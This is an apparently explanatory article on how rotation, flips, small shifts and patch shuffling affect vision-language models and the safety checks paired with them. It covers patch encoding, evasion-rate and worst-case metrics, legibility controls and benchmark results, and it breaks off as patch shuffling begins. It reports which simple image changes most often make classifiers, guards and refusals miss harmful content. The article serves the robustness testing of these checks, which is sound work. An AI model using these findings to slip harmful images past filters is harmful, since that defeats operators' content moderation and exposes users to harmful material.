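# How rotation, patch shuffling, occlusion and polygon noise affect safety checks in vision-language models

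## How vision-language models read images and how safety checks are tested

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Companies use these models in consumer assistants, medicine, finance and office software. Operators usually pair them with a safety check, meaning any component that decides whether an image or request is harmful.

Simple changes to an image can alter both a vision-language model's answer and its safety decision, though a person will often still recognise what the image shows. Geometric changes, such as rotation, flipping or patch shuffling (reordering the pieces of an image), move content to another place. Pixel-level changes, such as noise, occlusion (covering part of the image) or polygon overlays (drawing translucent triangles or other straight-edged shapes on top), alter pixel values where they are. Neither kind requires knowledge of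 the model, whereas optimised perturbations usually do because they are computed to raise the model's error, typically from its gradients.

How much damage a change to an image does depends on how the model turns pixels into text, and the damage measured in a test also depends on what the test counts as a failure.

### From pixels to an answer

Most current vision-language models have three parts, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on running them more efficiently. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector maps those vectors into the space the language model works in, and the language model writes the answer. *PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this design simple enough to trace step by step. The model is old, but newer ones keep the same layout.

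In its smallest setting, PaliGemma 2 takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Like its predecessor, which *PaliGemma* (2024) describes, it resizes every image to a fixed square. A square photograph of 3,584 pixels a side therefore shrinks sixteenfold in each direction before it reaches any learned part of the model, and lettering ten pixels tall ends up less than one pixel tall.

The encoder then cuts the image into patches, small squares of 14 by 14 pixels. Sixteen fit along each side, which gives 256. In general, an image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches of side P. This formula comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, the type of network that most vision encoders now use. The grid is fixed regardless of content, so a face may fall inside one patch or across four.

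Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. The encoder flattens them into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix E, which yields a vector of fixed length. This vector is a token: the unit that represents one patch, or one piece of text, inside the model. The encoder adds a position encoding, a signal that marks where in the image the patch lay. For patch number i the result is

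zᵢ = xᵢE + pᵢ

where xᵢ is the flattened patch and pᵢ the position encoding.

The 256 tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains self-attention, in which every token takes in a weighted mixture of all the others, and a small network that processes each token separately. Because self-attention covers the whole image from the first layer on, a token that at first represented only a patch of sky soon carries information about the rest of the scene, and altering one patch can change all 256 tokens.

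A linear projection carries the encoder's output into the language model, which receives the 256 image tokens in front of the text tokens. In PaliGemma the image tokens can also attend to the question, so what the language model makes of a picture depends partly on what the user asks. The answer then comes out one token at a time. *LRCP* gives the standard expression for its probability:

p(Y | Fᵛ, Fᵗ) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | Fᵛ, Fᵗ, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

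Here Fᵛ stands for the image tokens, Fᵗ for the text tokens and yⱼ for the j-th token of the answer Y. The same formula applies to refusals and all other replies. If a change to the image shifts Fᵛ far enough, the opening words of a refusal become less probable, and the rest of the reply depends on the opening the model produced.

Processing more image tokens takes more compute. In the smallest PaliGemma 2 model, going from 224 to 896 pixels raised the training compute per example by a factor of 23.5. Many newer models merge neighbouring patches to reduce the number of tokens. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives the sizes for LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, and InternVL3.5; *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives them for Gemma 3; and *VTCBench* (2025) gives the token formulas for Alibaba's Qwen models. The last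 column below is calculated from these figures.

| Model | Image size in pixels | Patch grid | Tokens passed to the language model | Pixels behind one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (smallest setting) | 224 × 224, fixed | 16 × 16 | 256 | 14 × 14 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336, padded to a square | 24 × 24 | 576 | 14 × 14 |
| InternVL3.5 (single view) | 448 × 448 | 32 × 32 | 256 | 28 × 28 |
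| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896, fixed | 64 × 64 | 256 | 56 × 56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | variable; 896 × 896 here | 64 × 64 | 1,024 | 28 × 28 |
| Qwen3-VL | variable; 896 × 896 here | 56 × 56 | 784 | 32 × 32 |

Gemma 3 averages each block of sixteen patches into one token. Qwen3-VL merges each block of four with a small learned network (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). It processes images at their original resolution, so its token count changes in small steps with image size. For example, cutting an 896-pixel square to half its width reduces the count from 784 to 392. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) notes that token count has varied with image size throughout the line since Qwen2-VL. InternVL3.5 can split a large image into several sub-images and encode each one separately, so no sub-image contains the whole of an object that crosses a boundary.

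### Position encodings

Self-attention has no built-in order, so without position encodings the encoder would treat the image as what Dosovitskiy and colleagues call a "bag of patches". They use a learned vector for each slot in the grid. At the start of training these vectors carry no information about rows and columns, and the model must learn from its training images which slots are neighbours. Each vector is tied to its slot, so whatever content is in the top-left corner receives the top-left vector.

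Dosovitskiy and colleagues also measured how much this information improves accuracy. They trained versions of one encoder with and without it and tested each on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with five labelled examples per class. Accuracy was 61.4% without position encodings and 64.2% with the simple learned table. More elaborate encodings, which gave row and column separately or coded the distance between patches, reached 64.0%. An encoder can evidently recognise a good deal from the patches alone. However, the version without positions was trained that way from the start, and a model that has learned to rely on positions may react quite differently when they are wrong.

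A learned position table fits only one grid size, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues interpolated between its entries for larger images. Newer models that accept any size tend to use rotary encodings, which rotate parts of the vectors that self-attention compares. The angle grows with position, so the comparison between two patches reflects the offset between them, such as three columns across and one row down. *Event-Priori-Based Vision-Language Model for Efficient Visual Understanding* (2025) describes a two-dimensional version in Qwen2-VL's vision encoder. According to *Counting Circuits* (2026), Qwen3-VL's language model uses a scheme that encodes time, horizontal position and vertical position together. Location therefore enters Qwen3-VL through both its vision encoder and its language model.

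Different changes to an image affect different terms of the sum xᵢE + pᵢ. Shuffling an image exactly along the patch borders keeps the 588 numbers in each patch the same and changes only the position each patch is paired with. Rotating it by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90° changes both the content of the patches and where that content lies. Overlaying a shape keeps every position the same and changes xᵢ in the patches the shape touches. A shape that covers a tenth of a 224-pixel image touches at least 26 of the 256 patches. These distinctions hold only at the encoder's input, because self-attention then mixes the tokens.

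### Image classifiers, guard models and refusals

Image classifiers are the oldest kind of safety check. They take an image with no accompanying request and return either a label, safe or unsafe, or a score that the operator compares with a threshold. Most combine a general-purpose feature extractor with a small decision layer. According to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), Q16 takes features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and compares them with two learned text vectors, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative. NudeNet, a nudity detector, dates from 2019 and Q16 from 2022, but both are still used. *ShieldCLIP* (2026), for example, used them to label generated images and accepted an image as safe only when both classified it as benign.

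A guard model is a vision-language model that someone has trained or prompted to label content as safe or unsafe. It can weigh the image together with the user's words. *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, defines the task as a function

f(x, P) → (y, z, c)

The input x contains the user's query, any images and, where needed, the assistant's reply. P is the policy, a list of plain-language rules that the operator can change without retraining. The output y is the label safe or unsafe, c is the rule the content breaks, and z is optional reasoning. The same picture can be unsafe under one policy and safe under another, so a test of image changes has to hold the policy fixed. It also has to state the mode of operation, because SingGuard can return a label immediately or check the rules one by one first. *ProGuard* (2025) instead uses a fixed list of harm categories, and its guard may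 name a new category when none fits.

Some guards do more than label content safe or unsafe. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained guards that rate an image, a request or a reply on a five-level scale and also give a harm category and a continuous risk score. They used the extra levels because three existing guards that they ran on the same requests and replies often disagreed, and a majority vote would have hidden which cases were in dispute. A continuous score also helps in a robustness test. If rotation lowers an image's score from 0.93 to 0.55 and the threshold is 0.5, a yes-or-no test records no change, although the image is now close to passing.

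The answering model can itself serve as the safety check by declining to help. Its output is free text, so testers have to decide which replies count as refusals. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025), a test of refusals, used three language models as judges. It sorts replies into four types: direct answers; direct refusals; indirect refusals, in which the model offers something else instead; and what it calls safe completions, in which the model does the harmless part of the task and warns about the rest. Every task was to describe an image containing a written instruction, which was harmful in half of the set and benign in the other half.

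Refusal rates depend heavily on how replies are categorized. For GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, the judges counted 14.5% of replies to the harmful images as refusals, but this figure includes safe completions, which made up 12.9% of all replies. Ren and colleagues exclude these in a corrected measure, which leaves 1.6%. Qu and colleagues counted every refusal as a verdict of "unsafe" so that they could compare chat models with classifiers.

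The three kinds overlap in practice. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists two models, SafeQwen2.5-VL and SafeLLaVA, that answer a question about an image and sort the image into one of 20 safety categories in the same pass. A service may also run a guard model and an answering model with different encoders and input sizes. The two models then turn the same photograph into different tokens, so a change that hides content from the guard may not hide it from the answering model.

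### Lost content and missed content

Suppose a safety check flags 90% of a set of harmful images, but only 70% after someone blurs them. The blur may be so heavy that people can't tell what many of the images show, in which case the harmful content is effectively gone and passing them is not an error. The check has been evaded only if it misses content that people still recognise at a glance. Both cases are recorded as "not flagged", so the drop in the flag rate doesn't show which one occurred.

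A test therefore needs a legibility control, which checks whether people can still recognise the relevant content after the change. The judges should not have seen the original images, because they could fill in the missing content from memory. They need the option to answer that they cannot tell, and the set needs some harmless images so that guessing "harmful" is not always right. The count excludes images that fail this control.

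Published tests vary in how carefully they check that altered images keep their content. Qu and colleagues removed by hand the images whose content had changed. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, tuned each change until at most 2 of 50 sample images were unrecognisable. Because that sample is small, 2 unrecognisable images in 50 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A share near 14% would be enough to explain many reported drops in detection.

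Software can sometimes replace human judges. Ren and colleagues could test the DUAL-Bench images with a text-recognition program because the harmful content is writing, and the program scored 99%. Five human participants judged a further sample of 120. No comparable program exists for photographs of injuries or gestures.

Ren and colleagues also note that a model with poor perception can appear to avoid needless refusals when it has merely failed to recognise the risky content. For a classifier or a guard, this is still evasion if people can recognise the image, since the image goes through and people will see it. The consequences may be milder for an answering model, because it cannot repeat text it cannot read. It therefore helps to record whether the harmful content appears in the reply as well as whether the model refused. Such a model needs better perception, and more training in when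 to refuse would do little to fix the problem.

Matched harmless images help to tell these causes apart. DUAL-Bench pairs each harmful instruction with a benign one of similar structure and applies the same change to both with the same settings. When the researchers made the type smaller, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.72 on benign images and from 0.70 to 0.34 on harmful ones. The model was having trouble reading, which explains at least part of the decline on harmful images. This result is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's premise, because Ren and colleagues kept smaller type and four other changes on the ground that they leave reading ability intact.

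### Evasion rate and recall

The most familiar measure of a safety check is recall, the share of all harmful images that it flags. Researchers often compare recall before and after images are altered, but this can hide most of the changes in which images are flagged. The evasion rate is a more direct measure. It is the share of harmful images flagged in their original form that the check no longer flags once they are altered.

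Suppose a safety check flags 900 of 1,000 harmful images. After all 1,000 are rotated, it misses 90 of those 900 and flags 40 of the 100 it missed before.

| | Flagged after rotation | Missed after rotation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged when unchanged | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Missed when unchanged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The evasion rate is 90/900, or 10%, but recall falls only from 90% to 85% because the 40 new detections offset almost half of the losses. The 10% describes the chances of someone who wants to post a particular image that the check has already blocked, since the new detections are irrelevant to them. An operator who wants to know how many harmful images will get through if every image arrives rotated should look at recall. A report that includes the whole table gives both readers the figure they need.

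The evasion rate can be corrected for legibility by leaving out images whose content people cannot recognise. Suppose these make up 30 of the 90 missed images and 20 of the 810 that the check still flags. The check then misses 60 of 850 legible images, and the evasion rate falls from 10% to 7.1%. Wrong labels can also inflate the rate. Human reviewers checked 4,500 items of the SafeAtlas data and found 94.3% correctly labelled. If some images in a "harmful" set are harmless, a check that stops flagging them after the images are altered has improved, but the test counts this as evasion.

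Papers use different names for these measures. In UnsafeBench, robust accuracy is the share of correctly classified images that the classifier still gets right after they are altered. For harmful images, this is one minus the evasion rate. Papers on attacks usually call one minus robust accuracy the attack success rate.

### Several changes at once

The worst-case evasion rate is the share of the same starting images that get past the safety check under at least one of a set of changes. It accounts for people who try another change when rotating an image fails.

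It does not follow from the separate rates. Let four changes each have an evasion rate of 10% on the 900 images:

- If the same 90 images escape every time, the worst-case rate is 10%.
- If the failures are independent, it is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4%, or about 310 images.
- If no image escapes under more than one change, it is 4 × 10% = 40%, or 360 images.

An average failure rate of 10% can accompany a worst-case rate of 40%, and only results for each image show where a check falls in this range. If the same 90 images failed under every change, that would suggest they were already close to the threshold. If no image failed under more than one change, each change would seem to exploit a different weakness, and fixing one would leave the others open.

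Adding changes to a test can raise the worst-case rate but never lower it, so two worst-case rates are comparable only if the tests use the same set of changes. The rate also depends on which images are counted. Stimberg and colleagues count an image as correct only if the model is right under every change, but their figure covers all images, including those the model would have misjudged without any change.

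Chance can inflate the result too. Chat models and guards that sample their wording may judge the same unchanged image differently from one run to the next. If each run has an independent 2% chance of missing a flagged image, four runs on unchanged images give a "worst-case evasion rate" of 7.8%. Ren and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero for every model except ChatGPT-5, which does not allow it. When the temperature can't be set to zero, repeating the test a few times on the unchanged images shows how much of the rate is noise.

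### Over-refusal and image similarity

A check that flagged every rotated picture would have an evasion rate of zero but would be useless. A test therefore has to apply the same changes to harmless images and report over-refusal, the refusing or flagging of harmless content. If a check flags 30 of 1,000 harmless images when they are upright and 80 when they are rotated, over-refusal has risen from 3% to 8%. The 40 new detections in the example above would then be less impressive, because the check may have flagged those pictures mostly for being rotated rather than for what they show.

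DUAL-Bench uses the term "over-refusal" slightly differently. Its requests are harmless ("Describe the image."), but the images contain harmful text. Whether a refusal is excessive depends on how much one thinks describing the image spreads the harm. Ren and colleagues explicitly leave this judgment to developers, and their figures should not be compared with over-refusal rates on wholly harmless images.

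Image-similarity scores measure how far a change has moved an image from its original. Pixel-based scores, such as mean squared error, compare the values at each location. Embedding-based scores pass both images through an encoder such as CLIP and take the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Wang and colleagues treated images with a score above 0.95 as near-duplicates and kept only the best image in each group.

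Similarity scores cost almost nothing to compute, but they can't reliably replace human judges in deciding whether an image is still legible. Turning a photograph upside down changes nearly every pixel and produces a large pixel error, yet most people can still say what it shows. Embedding scores avoid this problem, but many safety checks use the same kind of encoder. A change that disrupts CLIP's embedding will lower the similarity score and may also cause a CLIP-based classifier to misclassify the image. A test that discarded low-scoring images as illegible would then discard the evasions it was meant to find.

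## Rotations and flips

Turning an image by 90 degrees moves every patch to a new place in the grid and also turns the pixels inside it. Take PaliGemma 2's grid of 16 by 16 patches, and count rows from the top and columns from the left, starting at 0. A clockwise quarter turn moves the patch at row r, column c as follows:

(r, c) → (c, 15 − r)

The top-left patch, at (0, 0), moves to (0, 15) in the top-right corner. The patch at (0, 5) moves to (5, 15), about a third of the way down the right edge. No patch stays in place, because that would require both r = c and r + c = 15, and 15 is odd.

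A quarter turn also moves the pixel at (a, b) within a 14 by 14 pixel patch to (b, 13 − a). The patch has the same 588 numbers in a different order, so multiplying them by the matrix E usually gives a different vector. A patch of plain blue sky is an exception because all its pixels are alike. For most other patches, a quarter turn changes both terms of the sum xᵢE + pᵢ.

Half turns and flips follow similar rules:

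| Change | New place of the patch at (r, c) | New place of the pixel at (a, b) in its patch |
|---|---|---|
| 90° clockwise turn | (c, 15 − r) | (b, 13 − a) |
| 180° turn | (15 − r, 15 − c) | (13 − a, 13 − b) |
| Horizontal flip | (r, 15 − c) | (a, 13 − b) |
| Vertical flip | (15 − r, c) | (13 − a, b) |

Unlike a 180-degree rotation, a vertical flip mirrors a picture as well as turning it upside down, so writing comes out inverted and back to front.

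Rotation also affects rotary encodings, which depend on the offset between patches. If one patch is three columns to the right of another and one row below it, a clockwise quarter turn puts it three rows below and one column to the left. Every pair of patches gets a new offset, although the distance between them stays the same.

These rules also hold for rectangular photographs in PaliGemma 2 and Gemma 3, because both models squeeze the photograph into a square, and the result is the same whether the quarter turn comes before or after. Qwen3-VL keeps the original shape, so a quarter turn swaps the numbers of rows and columns in the grid. A photograph 896 pixels wide and 448 high gives 28 rows of 56 patches before the turn and 56 rows of 28 after it.

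A 30-degree turn blurs the image slightly, because most of the new pixel positions fall between the old ones and the software has to interpolate by averaging neighbouring pixels. The corners also no longer fit the frame. Enlarging the canvas keeps the whole picture, but a 224-pixel square then needs a canvas of about 306 pixels a side, and 46% of it is empty. If the model resizes this canvas to 224 pixels, everything in the picture shrinks to 73% of its former size. Keeping the original canvas avoids the shrinking but cuts off about 15% of the picture and still leaves blank corners. The results of a 30-degree test therefore also reflect the effects of blur and of either smaller objects or missing content.

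### Why models do better on upright images

A model f is rotation-invariant if it gives the same output for an image x and every rotated copy of x, meaning f(Rx) = f(x) for every rotation R. Neither of the two main kinds of vision network has this property by design.

Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision before transformers, slide small filters across the image. Since the same filter covers every location, an object that moves sideways produces the same response in a new place. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, note that vision transformers do not have this property, called translation equivariance, built in. Neither architecture has built-in rotation equivariance. A convolutional filter that responds to horizontal edges responds weakly once a quarter turn makes those edges vertical. Removing a vision transformer's position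 encodings would not be enough to make it rotation equivariant, because rotation also reorders the pixels inside each patch, which changes the tokens.

Researchers knew that convolutional networks were sensitive to rotation well before vision-language models became common. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019) found that small rotations combined with small shifts made image classifiers misclassify many pictures they had previously classified correctly. The researchers tried many combinations on each picture, so their results describe the worst case rather than typical performance.

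Any tolerance a model has to rotation must therefore come from its training images, and most photographs are upright, with sky at the top and eyes above mouths. Training adjusts the weights to suit such images, and errors on sideways pictures have little effect on training if those pictures are rare. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) and *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) both suggest this explanation for their results. It is plausible, but a proper test would require training matched models on photographs with different mixes of orientation.

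Qiu and colleagues tested the encoders separately by rotating pictures of single written characters and measuring the cosine similarity between each encoder's outputs before and after rotation. In CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, similarity stayed high up to about 30 degrees and then declined, most steeply in DINOv2. Because similarity remained relatively high in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder even at larger angles, Qiu and colleagues infer that the encoder retains the needed information and that the language model fails to use it. The high similarity is weak evidence for this, since black strokes on a white background may produce similar vectors whichever character they form.

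### What flips cost in VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) has the broadest measurements. It tests 49 kinds of image change, 42 at three levels of severity and 7, including both flips, that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. Its main averages cover nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions, so the scores measure how well they understood the images rather than how often they refused, which DUAL-Bench measures.

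Saxena and colleagues used 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which asks university-level questions about figures and diagrams. They also ran every model without the images. On average, the image added 46.7 percentage points to accuracy on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where models can answer more questions from the text alone. The last two columns of the table below show the average loss divided by these figures.

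| Change | Loss on MMBench (points) | Loss on MMMU-Pro (points) | Share of the image's benefit lost, MMBench | Share of the image's benefit lost, MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 | 22% | 35% |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 | 15% | 30% |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 | 22% | 12% |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 | 7% | 3% |

Flips removed a larger share of the image's benefit on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, as the last two columns show. The absolute losses on MMMU-Pro were small mainly because the image provided less benefit to begin with. This casts doubt on Saxena and colleagues' interpretation of the larger losses on MMBench as a sign that flips harm perception far more than reasoning.

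The vertical flip changed 12.4% of all MMBench answers from right to wrong and 2.0% from wrong to right. The models had answered about 88% of the questions correctly before the flip, so they lost roughly one correct answer in seven, which is the closest equivalent here to an evasion rate. InternVL3.5-4B did worst, with 15.7% of its answers going from right to wrong.

Flipping images vertically hurt performance on MMBench more than 39 of the 42 graded changes did at their strongest setting. Rotation was one of those 39, but Saxena and colleagues tested it only at 5, 15 and 30 degrees, so their results give little evidence of how models handle sideways photographs.

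A later version of *VLM-RobustBench*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models from five families and adds a proprietary one, GPT-5.4-mini. Its abstract reports the same losses as the March version for other changes, about 8 points for light glass blur and up to 34 for the worst change. Its lay summary still lists turning an image upside down among the mild changes that can do more harm than strong noise. The general pattern has held for more models, but the averages of 10.3 and 6.9 points cover only the nine open models.

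Some of those lost points may not be errors. Suppose a photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and the question asks which animal is on the left. After a horizontal flip, the correct answer is the dog, but the answer key still lists the cat, so a model that reads the flipped picture correctly loses the point. If 4% of the questions were like this, a perfect model would lose 4 points. Saxena and colleagues changed only the images and do not describe adjusting the answer key. Their averages could therefore count some correct answers as failures, and the totals alone do not show how many.

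Rotating or flipping an image doesn't change the correct label in most safety decisions. An upside-down weapon, for example, is still a weapon. One exception is the Nazi swastika, where a flip can change the correct label because the mirror image, with the arms facing left, marks Buddhist temples on Japanese maps.

### Why visible severity predicts difficulty poorly

Within one kind of change, more severe versions usually reduced accuracy more on MMBench, but this pattern was weaker on MMMU-Pro. The rank correlation between severity and lost accuracy averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, where 1 means that each step up in severity always lowered accuracy further. The order was not consistent for 30% of the model-and-change combinations on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro.

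Some of this disorder is probably noise. Most changes at the lowest setting lower the score by less than a point, and one point on MMBench is about nine questions, so a few borderline questions can put the levels in the wrong order. Saxena and colleagues argue that the violations reflect real model behaviour because they fixed the random seeds. Fixed seeds make a result repeatable, but another sample of questions could still have given a different order.

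The mismatch is much clearer between different kinds of change. JPEG compression at its harshest setting, which leaves visible blocks, lowered scores by 0.3 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 0.6 for the InternVL3.5 models. Glass blur at its lightest setting, which jumbles pixels with their near neighbours, lowered them by 7.0 and 9.8 points. Enlarging the image by interpolation lowered scores by 26 to 34 points at the highest setting, depending on the model, and was the most damaging change on MMBench for all nine models.

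Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how each change affects the image patches. Darkening an image scales down the numbers in each patch together, so their pattern stays largely recognisable. Warping or jumbling the pixels breaks up the edges and textures that the encoder's matrix has adapted to. This explanation fits most of their results, but colour inversion caused a 10.1-point drop even though it leaves every pixel in place.

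Glass blur became less harmful as the setting increased. In the Qwen3-VL family, the loss fell from 7.0 points at the lowest level to 5.6 and then 4.1. The setting controls how strongly the image is smoothed, and heavier smoothing may have averaged away some of the jumbling. If so, the setting tracked how blurred the picture looked, but the damage came mostly from the jumbling. Testing a safety check with only the strongest version of each change can therefore miss the most harmful version.

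### Small shifts and 30-degree turns

Rosenfeld and colleagues studied small image changes, many of which people would barely notice. They made 27 altered copies of each image, including eight sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels and two 30-degree rotations, one in each direction, on a canvas large enough to hold the whole picture. Pixels shifted off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge.

Even a tiny shift changes what the encoder receives. If patches are 14 pixels wide and the image moves by 4 pixels, each patch takes in a strip that used to belong to its neighbour, and a shape that was centred in one patch may straddle two. In one example, a two-pixel shift made Qwen2.5-VL-7B change its answer on whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies.

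The table shows the share of images for which at least one altered copy received a different answer. The questions came from NaturalBench, which asks simple questions about ordinary photographs. The two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered a smaller sample of 560. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its figures are mostly of historical interest.

| Model | Changed under at least one of two 30° turns | Changed under at least one of eight shifts |
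|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 17% |
| InternVL | 21% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 27% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 17% |

Both columns are worst-case figures, and the shifts had four times as many chances to change an answer. In most models, the two turns still affected about as many images as the shifts did, or more, which suggests that a single turn is usually more disruptive than a single shift.

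Rotation itself may not cause all of the changed answers, however. Rosenfeld and colleagues also shrank images to 90% of their size and filled the border with black or white, and this alone changed answers for 6% to 12% of images in the five open models. Rotating an image on an enlarged canvas also adds blank corners, and if the model has a fixed input size, the content shrinks even further.

A changed answer also isn't necessarily worse, since the first answer may have been wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 79% of the unaltered NaturalBench questions, but 88% of those where no visual change affected its answer. Unstable answers were therefore more likely to have been wrong before the image was altered, which resembles a safety check whose score was already close to the threshold.

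Their study also directly addresses the left-right problem. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to separate questions whose answer depends on orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, from those whose answer doesn't, such as whether a man is wearing a grey suit. They then rotated the images through a full circle in 30-degree steps. Answers changed much more often in the first group, as they should, but a considerable number also changed in the second, where rotation shouldn't affect the answer. The sorting relied on the wording of the questions, so a few may be in the wrong group, but this is still the best evidence here that rotating an image causes real errors.

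Rotation affected questions about text more than other questions, at least in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The two 30-degree turns changed the answer for 26% of images in DocVQA, a set of scanned documents, 23% in TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, and 14% in SeedBench, a broader set of visual questions. A safety check may therefore have more trouble with a tilted image when it has to read a threatening message than when it has to recognise a knife.

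### Which orientations models can name

RotBench tests a more basic skill, whether models can tell which way up a picture is. Niu and colleagues collected 350 photographs and rotated each one counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They removed pictures that look much the same whichever way they are turned, such as a table seen from above. The models chose among the four angles, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The results below are for the smaller set of 50 photographs, with no extra hints.

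| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The human scores are slightly inflated because Niu and colleagues discarded any picture that at least two of their three evaluators got wrong. But the gap is too large for this filtering to explain.

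GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could nearly always tell when a picture was upright and usually when it was upside down. At 90 and 270 degrees, they scored about as well as a model that can tell a picture is on its side but guesses which way it was turned. Such a model would average 50% over the two angles, and GPT-5 averaged exactly that. The older GPT-4o was strongly biased towards "counter-clockwise". When Niu and colleagues gave it only sideways pictures and asked which way each had been turned, it gave that answer for 248 of the 300 turned counter-clockwise and 259 of the 300 turned clockwise.

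Niu and colleagues supplied captions, depth maps and object outlines, and asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the gains were small and inconsistent. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 rotated photographs from another collection. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from almost zero to about 80%, but at 90 and 270 degrees, gains at one angle were repeatedly cancelled by losses at the other. Niu and colleagues suspect a limit in the vision encoder. The patch formula shows that the two angles produce different tokens, so any such limit would lie in how the later layers use them.

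A voting method worked better. It rotates the picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks the model to name the orientation of each copy, and subtracts the added rotation from each answer to get a vote for the original orientation. One copy is always upright and another upside down, the two positions GPT-4o names most reliably. When the votes from those two copies agree, they can outvote errors on the sideways copies. With this method, GPT-4o scored between 80% and 88% at every angle, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B between 52% and 56%. The method needs four model calls per picture and works only if the original rotation was a multiple of 90 degrees, which limits its use for correcting orientation before classification.

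A model that fails RotBench may still recognise what a rotated picture shows, just as a person can read a word on a spinning record without being able to say what angle it was at. A safety check only needs the content, so RotBench's results are a warning about how models handle orientation, but they don't measure how often rotated images evade safety checks.

### Photographs, sketches and symbols

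Qiu and colleagues tested whether the kind of picture affects how well models recognize rotations. They showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The second image was a rotated copy of the first in half of the cases and a rotated copy of something else in the rest. The figures below give the share of true matches that each model accepted for rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

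| Model | Photographs | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 96% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 81% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55% | 40% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29% | 21% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

All but the smallest model did better on photographs than on sketches. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models recognise the object first and use it as a shortcut, which works less well when a drawing has little colour, texture or background. Written characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, seemed harder still. GPT-5.2 accepted 70% of the true matches and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55%. But Qiu and colleagues turned the characters by 10 to 90 degrees, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the others, and this result is less firm than the gap between photographs and sketches.

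A bias toward answering "no" explains Qwen3-VL-8B's near-zero scores more simply than blindness to rotation does. The model answered "no" to almost every pair, so it also rejected all the false matches. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, or a picture of one character at four angles, made several models more likely to say "yes", but often made them worse at rejecting false matches. For characters from the Malayalam script, the picture raised Qwen3-VL-30B's acceptance of true matches from 2% to 87% but lowered its correct rejections of false ones from 100% to 23%. Much of the apparent improvement in perception was therefore a greater tendency to say "yes". A safety check can likewise flag more rotated images without getting better at telling harmful ones from safe ones.

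Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to name the object from seven options, and accuracy was between 94.5% and 100% for every model and style of picture. Safety checks need to identify what is in a picture, not how far it has been turned, so this task is closer to their purpose. The result is less reassuring because the models received the original image together with the turned copy and could have named the object from the original alone, while a safety check usually receives only the turned copy.

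## Patch shuffling

Patch shuffling cuts an image into a k by k grid of equal blocks and rearranges them. Each block stays upright and keeps all its pixels, so the image contains the same colours. The blocks are usually larger than the patches a vision encoder processes, and their edges don't always line up with the patch edges.

Four blocks can be arranged in 24 orders, including the original, and sixteen can be arranged in about 2.1 × 10¹³. A random shuffle leaves an average of one block in its original place, regardless of the number of blocks. With four blocks, that is a quarter of the picture, so a random 2 by 2 shuffle is often quite mild.

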